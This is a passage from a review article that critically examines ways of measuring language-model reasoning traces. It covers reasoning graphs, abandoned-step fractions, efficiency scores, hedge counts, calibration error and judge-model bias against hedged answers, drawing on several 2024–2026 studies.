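| 5 | There are 20 multiples of 5 | 1 |
| 6 | Adding these counts some numbers twice | 4, 5 |
| 7 | There are 6 multiples of 15 | 6 |
| 8 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 4, 5, 7 |

Depth is the number of arrows on a route through the graph. Feng and colleagues use the shortest route from the problem to the answer, which here runs through step 4 and has a depth of 2. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest route, which runs through steps 4, 6 and 7 and has a depth of 4.

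The branching factor is the average number of arrows that leave a step. With ten arrows and eight steps, it is 1.25, or 1.67 without steps 3 and 8, which have no outgoing arrows. Three arrows leave the problem, but only the list is an alternative approach. Steps 4 and 5 are two parts of the same plan, and the branching factor counts splitting up a task the same way as trying another approach.

The model backtracks once, when it abandons the list and returns to the problem to begin step 4. A program that counts every return to an earlier step would also count step 5 as backtracking.

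The fraction of abandoned steps is 2/8, or 0.25, because the model abandoned steps 2 and 3. If the extracting model had treated the list as a single step, the fraction would be 1/7, or 0.14. Dividing the same text differently can therefore change the score by almost half.

### Review ratio and Failed-Step Fraction

Feng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these measures. They had ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Qwen models, answer 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Each model produced 16 traces per question, for a total of 4,800 in mathematics and about 3,200 in science.

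For each trace they measured its length in characters and its review ratio:

Review Ratio = characters in review passages / all characters

A review passage checks, restates or revisits existing material without advancing the solution. A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each passage as review or progress after reading the five passages on either side. The researchers also labelled 30 of the traces by hand. They classed 64% of the text in those traces as review, while the judge classed 55%, so the reported review ratios are probably somewhat low.

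The graphs supplied a third measure:

Failed-Step Fraction = failed nodes / all nodes

In Feng and colleagues' example graph, 5 of 16 nodes failed, so the Failed-Step Fraction is 0.31. "Failed" only means that the model abandoned the step. In the counting problem, everything in steps 2 and 3 is correct, and the list would eventually have reached 47. A model that added 33 and 20 and answered 53 would have a Failed-Step Fraction of zero despite its wrong answer.

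Even so, the measure may not be fully independent of correctness. Claude was prompted to colour "failed attempts" pink, with no explanation that "failed" meant abandoned. Claude did not have the correct answers, but it could have coloured a step pink because it noticed a mistake.

When Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often correct for most models in both mathematics and science. Traces with less review were also more often correct for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. All ten models were more often correct in both subjects when they abandoned a smaller share of their steps (a lower Failed-Step Fraction). In mathematics, the associations were most consistent on harder problems. On easy ones, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review.

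Depth had the opposite relationship with accuracy. In mathematics, nearly all the models were more often correct when the shortest route from problem to answer had more steps. A long text doesn't necessarily contain a long chain of dependent steps, so a character count can't measure depth.

The Failed-Step Fraction was the best of 15 graph measures that Feng and colleagues tried. A measure chosen this way usually looks slightly better than it is on the data used to choose it, so it needed a test on new questions.

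### Choosing traces and deleting branches

For that test, each model wrote 64 traces for every problem in AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and for every question in GPQA-Diamond. A program kept the answer from the trace with the lowest Failed-Step Fraction. This beat picking a trace at random for every model on both sets. Feng and colleagues report an AIME gain of up to 10% in their introduction and roughly 5–13% in their results. With 30 problems, a gain of ten percentage points means three more problems solved. Picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review usually helped too, but by less.

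They describe this as causal evidence, which seems too strong. Picking a trace does not change it, so the experiment shows only that the fraction predicts correctness, which it could do even if abandoned steps did no harm. They also didn't compare their method with taking the most common of the 64 answers, which needs no graph.

When Feng and colleagues repeated the selection on other competition problems, choosing Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced accuracy to zero. They suspect that Qwen had already seen these problems in training. Empty or broken traces could also produce this result, since selecting for the shortest trace would pick them first.

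Their other experiment did change the traces. They took 240 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT oss 120B, and cut each one off just after an abandoned branch. The model then continued eight times each with the branch left in place, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
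|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT oss 120B, first branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT oss 120B, last branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, so its text apparently kept influencing the model after the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Replacing the branch with a summary worked nearly as well in three of the four cases, which suggests that knowing about the failed attempt does less harm than having its full text in context.

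All 240 traces had gone wrong somewhere, so returning the model to an earlier point might help no matter what is deleted. The experiment lacks a control that deletes an equally long stretch the model had not abandoned. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from removing the abandoned branch.

### Is more exploration better?

Feng and colleagues found that, among 16 attempts at the same question, those that tried and dropped more ideas were right less often, and this held for every model they tested. More exploration therefore doesn't always improve reasoning, though a result from early 2025 seemed to suggest that it did. In that work, researchers improved models' answers by adding the word "wait" whenever a model was about to stop, which made it keep checking and trying alternatives.

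A model that starts with a good idea has nothing to abandon, so part of the association may simply reflect a lucky start. The deletion experiment suggests that abandoned branches are also harmful in themselves, but their result does not show that models should never change course. A model that starts with a bad idea can only succeed by dropping it, and one that refused to abandon anything would have a perfect score while keeping all its bad starts.

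Other studies disagree about branching. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which converts traces to trees, identifies excessive branching as a pattern behind failures, while *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) reports that exploration and branching correlate strongly with performance. Both findings can be true if stronger models branch more in general but each model branches most on the questions it gets wrong.

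### Efficiency in logic puzzles

Berdoz and colleagues wanted to measure how directly a trace leads to its solution. They used logic puzzles such as Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid so that each row and column has the right number. Each node is a single claim, such as "this cell holds a tent", and a program checks it against the puzzle.

Their efficiency score treats reasoning as a flow through the graph. The flow starts in equal parts at the claims that have no arrows into them. At each claim it divides equally among the outgoing arrows, until it reaches a claim with none. If m(v) is the share of the total flow that passes through claim v, then

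H = −Σ m(v) log m(v)

efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the graph and C is the smallest number of claims that states the whole solution. H is the entropy of the flow. It is highest when the flow spreads evenly over all the claims, which makes the efficiency zero. Efficiency approaches 1 as the flow concentrates on about as many claims as the solution needs.

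Two traces can both reach a correct answer and have very different efficiency scores. Berdoz and colleagues show two traces in which the same model solved the same puzzle, with efficiencies of 0.059 and 0.362.

Token count was almost uncorrelated with efficiency (r = −0.05) but correlated with verification overhead (r = 0.53), which compares the number of claims that check or follow from the solution with the number that lead to it. On average, longer traces were about as direct as shorter ones but had more checking after the solution.

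It is less clear whether efficiency measures quality. Efficiency had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of true claims in a trace, weaker than the correlations for graph size (−0.67) and number of tokens (−0.58). Berdoz and colleagues attribute the two stronger correlations to puzzle difficulty. But they did not compare attempts at the same puzzle, so difficulty could also have affected the correlation for efficiency.

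The formula doesn't always penalise dead ends, either. For the counting example, it gives an efficiency of 0.05, with C = 1 because the answer is stated as one number. Without the abandoned list, the efficiency falls to 0.03, although the trace is shorter and just as sound. The two abandoned steps carried less than an average share of the flow, so removing them leaves the flow more evenly spread. Larger graphs may behave differently, but training a model to raise this score might not make it follow fewer dead ends.

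Banfi and colleagues measured wasted effort differently and got different results from Berdoz and colleagues. On GPQA, they classed 49.0% of steps as inefficient and only 6.6% as verification or useful exploration. The results differ partly because Banfi and colleagues count a step as verification only if it repeats an earlier one, so checking a sum by a new method would not qualify. The judge model that labeled steps as redundant had also seen the correct solution, so some of those steps may have looked unnecessary only in hindsight.

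### How difficulty changes the shape

*DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to write its solution in a fixed format and to name the earlier steps that each step relies on, so the arrows don't have to be guessed. The paper uses this format to build 2,894 graphs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and compares them across six levels of difficulty.

Harder problems produced larger graphs. As difficulty rose, the most heavily used step in a solution fed into more later steps, while the largest number of earlier results combined in any one step grew only slowly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hard problems are complex mainly because the reasoning has to branch into several sub-tasks.

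They also report that graphs for harder problems are sparser, meaning that they contain a smaller share of their possible arrows. Most of this difference arises because graphs for harder problems have more steps. The average step had about 1.3 arrows at every difficulty level, while the number of possible arrows grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a graph with 10 steps has 29% of its possible arrows and a graph with 40 steps has 7%, even if nothing else about the reasoning changes.

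Zhang and colleagues call a solution perfect if its answer is right and every step before the answer leads to at least one further step. The counting example is not perfect, because nothing follows from step 3. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer 52.4% of the time but a perfect solution only 17.0%. With its thinking mode on, the figures rose to 64.0% and 35.9%. These percentages describe the solution shown to the user, not the thinking before it.

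Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models often find answers by searching instead of by strict inference. The standard is severe, though, because a single unused step fails the whole solution. If each step in a 20-step solution had a 95% chance of being used later, only 36% of solutions would pass.

Wrong solutions branched the most, and perfect ones had the smallest and densest graphs. Harder problems also produce large, branching graphs, so heavy branching may mainly indicate that a problem was too hard for the model. A teacher could still use heavy branching as a warning, but this does not mean the student should branch less.

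### Predicting whether code is correct

Fang and colleagues tested whether a program could predict from a graph of the reasoning whether the answer is right, using programming tasks and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They turned each trace into a "thought tree" and computed its depth, branching and about fifty other features, including length, vocabulary variety and the share of steps with each label. A simple classifier learned to predict correctness from these features.

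Fang and colleagues also made harder tasks by chaining programs, so that the output of one became the input of the next. They trained the classifier only on single programs and tested it on chains of two and three. Its accuracy reached 89%, and it often stayed above 70% on the chains.

The table compares the classifier with a baseline program that always predicts a model's more common outcome, right or wrong. If a model gets 94% of tasks right, this program is correct 94% of the time without looking at any trace. The baseline is calculated from each model's accuracy over the whole set of tasks.

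| Model and task | More common outcome | Thought-tree classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, predict a program's output | 94% | 88% |
| The same with three chained programs | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, fill in missing code | 69% | 79% |
| The same with three chained programs | 84% | 81% |
| QwQ-32B, fill in missing code | 51% | 79% |
| The same with three chained programs | 91% | 71% |

The classifier was clearly useful for filling in missing code in single programs. On chained programs it was usually no better than the constant guess, and for QwQ-32B it was much worse. Training on all levels together did not solve the problem of uneven outcomes. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted the output of single programs, the resulting classifier was 94% accurate but identified none of the wrong traces.

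A feature's link to success could also depend on the task. Passages that analysed the code were associated with success when models had to predict a program's output, but with failure when they had to translate a program into another language. Fang and colleagues suggest that in translation, models got stuck describing the original program.

The researchers then had the models retry some of the failed tasks, with a prompt based on the features that predict failure. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 wrong answers on single programs but only 10 of 66 on chains of three. These results are weak evidence of how useful the trees would be in practice, because the researchers retried only traces they already knew to be wrong. They also did not report how often an ordinary second attempt would have succeeded.

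### What a graph adds to length

Length is free to measure, so a graph is worth the trouble only if it predicts correctness better than length does. Banfi and colleagues made this comparison on GPQA with three small open models. Their predictor is a neural network that receives the graph but none of the text. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the answer was right, including the older tree method from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*

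| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph added 3 to 8 percentage points. Simple summaries of its shape did not account for the gain. For the 7B DeepSeek model, a predictor that used only the graph's step count, arrow count, density and arrows per step reached 60.5%, worse than length alone.

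The arrow types seem to matter most. CoT2Graph records whether a step follows from an earlier one by inference, uses it as background, comments on it, reflects on it or repeats it. When Banfi and colleagues kept all the arrows but hid their types, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost the same as for length. The network never saw the text, but a language model had read the steps to assign those types, so much of the network's advantage came from that model's interpretation of the text. This weakens the result as evidence for shape alone.

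Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test because the question's difficulty is the same for each answer. Banfi and colleagues had the 7B DeepSeek model answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, five times each. A random choice among the five was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a reward model, which scores the text of an answer, and 54.5% for CoT2Graph. Combining the graph with DeepSeek's uncertainty about its words raised accuracy to 56.1%. The graphs therefore carry some information about which attempt succeeded.

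The graphs contain very little information about which step went wrong. A version of the network that classified individual steps recognised about two thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the false ones, so a user who wants to find errors still needs to check the steps themselves.

Fang and colleagues also compared their features with length. Length was among the most informative features for filling in missing code, but a classifier that used only length did much worse on QwQ-32B's chained programs. Removing the tree features also lowered accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on the missing-code tasks. In both studies, length accounts for much of what structure can predict, and a graph adds a modest amount that varies with the task.

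### Dependence on the extracting model

A score is of little use if it changes with the model that extracts the graph, but average scores look fairly stable. Berdoz and colleagues found that efficiency varied by only 1.9% across six extracting models. Zhang and colleagues had several models extract the dependencies from the same kind of solutions, and a summary score combining correctness with the share of used steps stayed between 23.8% and 25.5%.

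Individual arrows are less reliable. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 inferences their system had extracted and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. An average over many graphs can still be useful despite such errors, but they matter more to a teacher or developer who wants to find where a single trace went wrong.

Banfi and colleagues compared 95 of their arrow labels with the majority vote of two people and a language model. The labels matched the vote in 85.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The researchers took all 95 pairs from three traces and chose them to represent each type of arrow about equally where possible. The sample therefore does not directly estimate accuracy over all the pairs in a trace, most of which may have no connection.

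Feng and colleagues report human checks of their review labels but not of their graphs. They note that every graph Claude wrote was a valid file, but a valid file can still contain wrong arrows. Random errors in the graphs would tend to weaken the link between the Failed-Step Fraction and correctness, but the team still found that link in all ten models.

### From one model to another

A measure of good reasoning should also work on traces from a model it was not trained on. Banfi and colleagues trained their network on one model's traces and tested it on another's. They scored it with macro F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally and is about 50 for random guessing.

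| Trained on | Tested on 7B DeepSeek | Tested on 14B DeepSeek | Tested on MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B DeepSeek | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| 14B DeepSeek | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

The network trained on MiMo's traces did nearly as well on the 7B DeepSeek model's traces as the network trained on that model. The network trained on the DeepSeek model's traces did no better than chance on MiMo's. Banfi and colleagues argue that MiMo's traces are more varied, so the network learns more general patterns from them. But even the network trained and tested on MiMo was barely above chance, so what it learned is unclear.

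Differences in style probably explain part of the difficulty. *ThinkProbe* (Kerkouri, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the structure of 4,200 traces that seven reasoning models wrote in response to 200 open-ended questions. Its system draws graphs with eight types of node and six types of arrow, without using a text-generating model. It then computes 19 metrics, grouped into breadth, depth, structure, metacognition (reasoning about one's own reasoning) and efficiency. In four of the five groups, the models differed from one another more than the subject areas did, by a factor of up to four.

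A structural profile may reflect which model wrote a trace more than what the question required. For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, a high score for breadth or depth could reflect how the model responds to every question. Feng and colleagues likewise found no pattern across their ten models that held for every measure, so they looked for associations within each model, then checked whether these recurred in others.

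The choice of models also limits these studies. Developers of closed models usually don't release full traces, so Berdoz and colleagues could measure GPT-5's accuracy on their puzzles but could not graph its reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from open models released in 2025, and even if the Failed-Step Fraction works for DeepSeek-R1, it would need new tests before anyone applied it to the strongest models of late 2026.

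## Counting expressions of uncertainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". Researchers count hedges in forecasters' explanations and in reasoning traces, on the theory that a careful reasoner admits doubt where the evidence is weak. But they can't tell from a hedge count whether the reasoner stated a level of confidence. The count also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the reasoner is right.

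### Two doctors who hedge equally often

Suppose two doctors each diagnose ten patients. Both write "possibly" in five notes and don't hedge in the other five. Both also state a probability in every note, 40% for the hedged diagnoses and 80% for the rest.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a hedge | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Notes that state a confidence | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right when 80% confident | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
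| Right when 40% confident | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Right overall | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |

A common way to compute calibration error is to group the cases by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |share right − stated confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of cases in a group and N is the total number of cases. For Doctor B this gives 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.40.

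These counts don't distinguish the two doctors until someone confirms the diagnoses. Measuring calibration requires outcomes, so it is not a structural metric. It also requires far more than ten cases, because a doctor who is right 80% of the time in the long run has only a 41% chance of getting exactly four out of five right.

Good calibration is not enough, either. A third doctor who wrote "possibly, 60%" in all ten notes and got six right would also have a calibration error of zero, but a reader couldn't tell from the notes which diagnoses to double-check.

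*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) traces the formal study of calibration to research on forecasting. It argues that researchers have to ask language models to state a probability, because users of a deployed model can't see the probabilities it assigns to its words.

### What a word list picks up

The simplest way to count hedges is to match words against a list. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) took a list from earlier research, counted the hedge words in each answer and treated a higher count as a sign of more uncertainty. This count tends to grow with the length of the answer, even if the model's uncertainty stays the same.

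A word list made for one kind of writing can also miss expressions of doubt in another. *U-Space* (2026) started with 61 published uncertainty cues, such as "dubious" and "improbable", and kept those that are a single token in a model's vocabulary. These words appeared in only 23% to 34% of traces from Gemma 4, and in 4% of its traces on a set of trivia questions.

Models tend to express doubt in plainer words. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5 to measure how often candidate words accompanied expressed uncertainty in four models' mathematical traces. "Wait" had the highest rate at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" at 32.9%, while "perhaps" had 8.2%, so the paper counts "wait" as a sign of uncertainty. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead puts "wait" under self-correction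 and "perhaps" and "maybe" under hedging, so the two lists would give very different hedge counts for the same trace.

Turning phrases into degrees of confidence is no easier. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the mean probability associated with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to science questions. "I think" averages 0.71, slightly above "almost certain" at 0.68 and about twice as high as "pretty clear" at 0.36. The list also includes "because" and "can", which most readers would not take as signs of doubt.

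### Hedges as a warning sign

A hedge can be harmless if the model goes on to settle the doubt. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore compare hedges with phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify":

Hedge-to-Verify Ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with three hedges and no checks scores 3, and one with three hedges and two checks scores 1. The formula counts phrases that announce a check, so "let me check" lowers the score even if the model then checks nothing.

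Pandey and colleagues build a separate word list for each model. From 90 of its traces, they take phrases of up to three words that occur in at least nine traces, and keep those whose meaning is clearly closer to hedging than to checking, or the reverse. They tested the ratio on 5,455 traces from seven models and three benchmarks. About a quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those were correct.

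They then reviewed the 54 answers marked wrong in this group and attributed 46 to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. The higher figure is less trustworthy because they did not review the answers marked correct, some of which may have been wrong.

The share of traces without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users see only a summary of these two models' reasoning, so part of the difference may come from how each company's summaries treat expressions of doubt.

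On average, the ratio ranked a random correct trace above a random wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's own stated confidence also averaged 75%, and trace length averaged 70%. Combining stated confidence with the ratio gave 79%, and combining it with length gave 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting hedges may therefore add little when trace length and stated confidence are already known.

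All these comparisons pool easy and hard questions, so they don't show that hedging harms reasoning. The results still help someone decide which answers to trust.

Even when hedges mark the weak points within a trace, they may not show that one model is less reliable than another. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose, and the calibration error of its answers fell from 0.096 to 0.034. But the share of reasoning steps in which a judge model found factual errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them found errors in 27.4% of steps before training and 40.7% after.

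The overall hedging rate barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. Both before and after training, a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A reader could therefore use hedges to decide which steps of a trace to check first, but not to detect that the trained model's reasoning contained many more errors.

Hedging and calibration can also change separately. The confidence-margin method in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* improved calibration, but on a set of competition problems the model used much the same mix of uncertainty phrases as before. Conversely, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that asking for hedges did not improve calibration. In one comparison using Mistral-7B, the request changed the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.251, whereas adjusting the wording to match a measured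 level of confidence cut it to between 0.109 and 0.120.

### Which behaviours go with right answers

The largest comparison of expressed doubt with accuracy comes from Nyandwi and colleagues, who collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were reasoning models, and the other seven served as a comparison. Three of the six benchmarks used only text, and the other three included images.

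GPT-4o, used as a judge, marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace. Four are expressing doubt ("uncertainty acknowledgment"), trying alternatives ("hypothesis testing"), revising an earlier step ("self-correction") and showing confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning ("confidence calibration"). The other five are planning, tracking goals, citing evidence, using appropriate knowledge and recognising what the available information can't settle.

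For each behaviour, they computed a measure called Behavioral Lift:

Lift = P(correct given the behaviour) − P(correct given no behaviour)

In the text models, for example, 99.6% of traces with confidence calibration were correct, compared with 20.0% of those without it, so the Lift is 79.6 percentage points. The table shows how common four behaviours were, as a range across the six benchmarks, and their Lift in points.

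| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-correction | 22–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Confidence calibration | 18–66% | 25–68% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Reasoning models expressed doubt, tried alternatives and corrected themselves far more often than the comparison models, but these behaviours had little or no positive association with correct answers. Confidence calibration was very strongly associated with correct answers and was about equally common in both groups. Nyandwi and colleagues also compared text traces of similar length, because longer traces give a model more opportunities to hedge. The reasoning models still expressed more doubt in all but the shortest fifth of traces.

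Expressed doubt is more closely associated with errors within each group of models than in the overall figures. In the image benchmarks, the Lift of expressed doubt was −30.2 among reasoning models and −24.8 among comparison models, but only −16.1 for the two groups together, because reasoning models both expressed doubt more often and were more accurate.

Self-correction mattered most in traces where the judge had found at least one failure. Among these, traces with self-correction reached the right answer 39 points more often than those without it. A model that makes no mistakes has nothing to correct, which helps explain the smaller Lift across all traces.

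In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain evidence more fully and counted an increase in uncertainty markers as one sign of better reasoning, whereas others treat more doubt as neutral or bad. Accuracy also rose, but they had rewarded correct answers and fuller use of evidence, not the markers.

### Eight attempts at the same question

To hold difficulty fixed, Nyandwi and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Small Qwen models answered each question eight times. The text questions were 250 mathematics problems, and the image questions came from the MathVista benchmark. The table shows the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between attempts with and without each behaviour.

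| Behaviour | Text, reasoning | Text, comparison | Images, reasoning | Images, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.6 | −9.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 | +2.8 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 | +15.3 | +6.2 |
| Confidence calibration | +30.5 | +51.8 | +18.6 | +34.2 |

For expressed doubt, only the −9.4 was clearly different from zero. Doubt therefore seems mainly a sign that the question is hard for the model. This fits the results for reasoning models on MathVista, where the share of traces that expressed doubt fell from 66.7% with 2 billion parameters to 43.7% with 32 billion.

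The near-zero figures are weaker evidence than they look. The text reasoning model solved most of these problems, and a question that it gets right all eight times contributes a difference of zero for every behaviour. The averages appear to include such questions, whereas Feng and colleagues dropped them. Doubt could have a larger effect, in either direction, on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

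### A judge that knew the answer

The result for confidence calibration has a more serious weakness. GPT-4o received the correct answer with each trace and had to record whether the trace reached it before assessing the trace's confidence. After marking an answer wrong, a judge may well conclude that any confidence in the trace was misplaced.

The labels suggest that this happened. The judge found confidence calibration in 84.7% of the correct text traces but only 0.6% of the incorrect ones, although 30.8% of the incorrect traces expressed doubt. By the study's definition, a model that is unsure because its reasoning is weak should count as well calibrated. Yet of the roughly 970 incorrect text traces that expressed doubt, at most about 17 received the label. Some of the others may have hedged early and then confidently given a wrong answer, but it's hard to believe that nearly all did.

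The label also differs from calibration in the usual sense, which compares stated confidence with outcomes over many cases. The judge instead decides whether each trace's tone suits its argument.

Nyandwi and colleagues ran several checks, but none of them removed the answer:

- Three other judge models labelled 600 mathematics traces and agreed with GPT-4o on confidence calibration at a kappa of 0.56 to 0.81. This makes a quirk of GPT-4o less likely. Judges that all know the answer could still share the same bias.
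- A manual review of 120 traces agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's labels for six behaviours. The labels are therefore not careless, but a reviewer who knows the answer can be swayed by it too.
- Randomly changing up to 20% of the labels left confidence calibration at or near the top and expressed doubt at the bottom. A judge influenced by the answer makes errors that all lean the same way, which random changes don't imitate.
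- The comparisons within a question rule out difficulty as the whole explanation. They cannot rule out a leak, because a judge that sees the answer can still favour the correct attempts.

Two further checks show that the label is not just another name for correctness. In the text models, it appeared on 95.9% of sound traces but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was not. However, the same judge also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so its overall impression of a trace could have shaped both labels. In the second check, a simple classifier could use the internal activity of two Qwen models to predict which of the correct traces had the label. The label therefore reflects some real difference among correct traces, though not necessarily one in calibration.

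The best remedy would be to repeat the labelling without the answer. Jiang and colleagues did this for their count of factual errors on 500 questions, and the share of wrong steps still rose from 28.8% to 46.2% after training. However, judging whether confidence is justified probably depends more on knowing the answer than judging a single medical fact does.

The finding on expressed doubt is more reliable. A judge can notice "I'm confused" without knowing the answer, and the other judges agreed with GPT-4o on this label with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.79. The finding also held for seven frontier models on graduate-level science questions, where responses that expressed doubt were correct 51.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the rest. That comparison again mixes easy and hard questions.

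### Telling a model to doubt itself

Nyandwi and colleagues ran a prompting experiment that did not need the judge, because they measured accuracy. They gave a small Qwen reasoning model one of two instructions. The first was to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant knowledge and notice missing information. The second was to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly sure.

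| Benchmark | Match confidence | No instruction | Doubt every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 62.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 49.8% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The differences from the uninstructed model on GPQA were not statistically significant. On the two mathematics sets, constant doubt clearly hurt, which is evidence against encouraging hedges for their own sake. This result doesn't show that ordinary hedging hurts, since a model that must add a caveat to every step behaves quite differently from one that hedges when it's unsure.

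The gains from the other instruction are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, the share of traces labelled as having calibrated confidence rose by only 3.4 points, while the share that used appropriate knowledge rose by 8 and the share that expressed doubt fell by 21. Any of these changes, or the advice to identify the relevant knowledge, could have produced the higher accuracy.

### How judges mark hedged answers

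If judge models give hedged answers lower scores, they can penalise a model for expressing real uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this effect by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Given a reference answer, the judge models had to decide whether each answer was correct.

GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% and 47.8%. The bias against hedging is not universal, since GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers (88.5%) than plain ones (86.5%). Human judges were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although only three people judged each version.

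Hedges could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither hedged. Adding hedges to only the stronger model's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%.

Some of the added phrases were stronger than ordinary hedges. An answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" sounds like a refusal, and a judge might reasonably not mark it correct. The study used short answers and judges from 2023 and 2024, so its figures may not apply to long traces or newer judges. But GPT-4o was also the judge in the 2026 study by Nyandwi and colleagues, and a bias against hedges could have made it less likely to rate a trace that expressed doubt as well calibrated.

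Telling a judge model to ignore tone can change its verdicts considerably. When Jiang and colleagues used GLM-4-32B as a judge without such an instruction, it found 14.3 points more errors in the trained model's steps than in the original model's. When they told it to ignore fluency and confident wording, the gap shrank to 7.7 points. Nearly half of the gap therefore seems to have depended on style, although the test doesn't separate the effect of hedges from that of other features of the prose.

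### When "I don't know" is one of the options

A model can write "perhaps" throughout a trace and still commit to an answer. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this commitment rather than counting such words. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from three medical sets: Indian entrance exams, American licensing exams and difficult real cases from the *JAMA* journals. In some versions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

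The wording of the fourth option made a large difference. On the *JAMA* cases where the other three options were all wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random guessing would select the fourth option 25% of the time. A model that could recognise that the three diagnoses were wrong should have avoided them whatever the fourth option said.

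Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, telling the models to choose the first if they could rule out every diagnosis and the second if they were not certain enough to decide. On average, the models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong diagnosis in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Given the instruction, these results are good evidence of overconfidence, but they don't measure calibration, because the models gave no probabilities for their answers.

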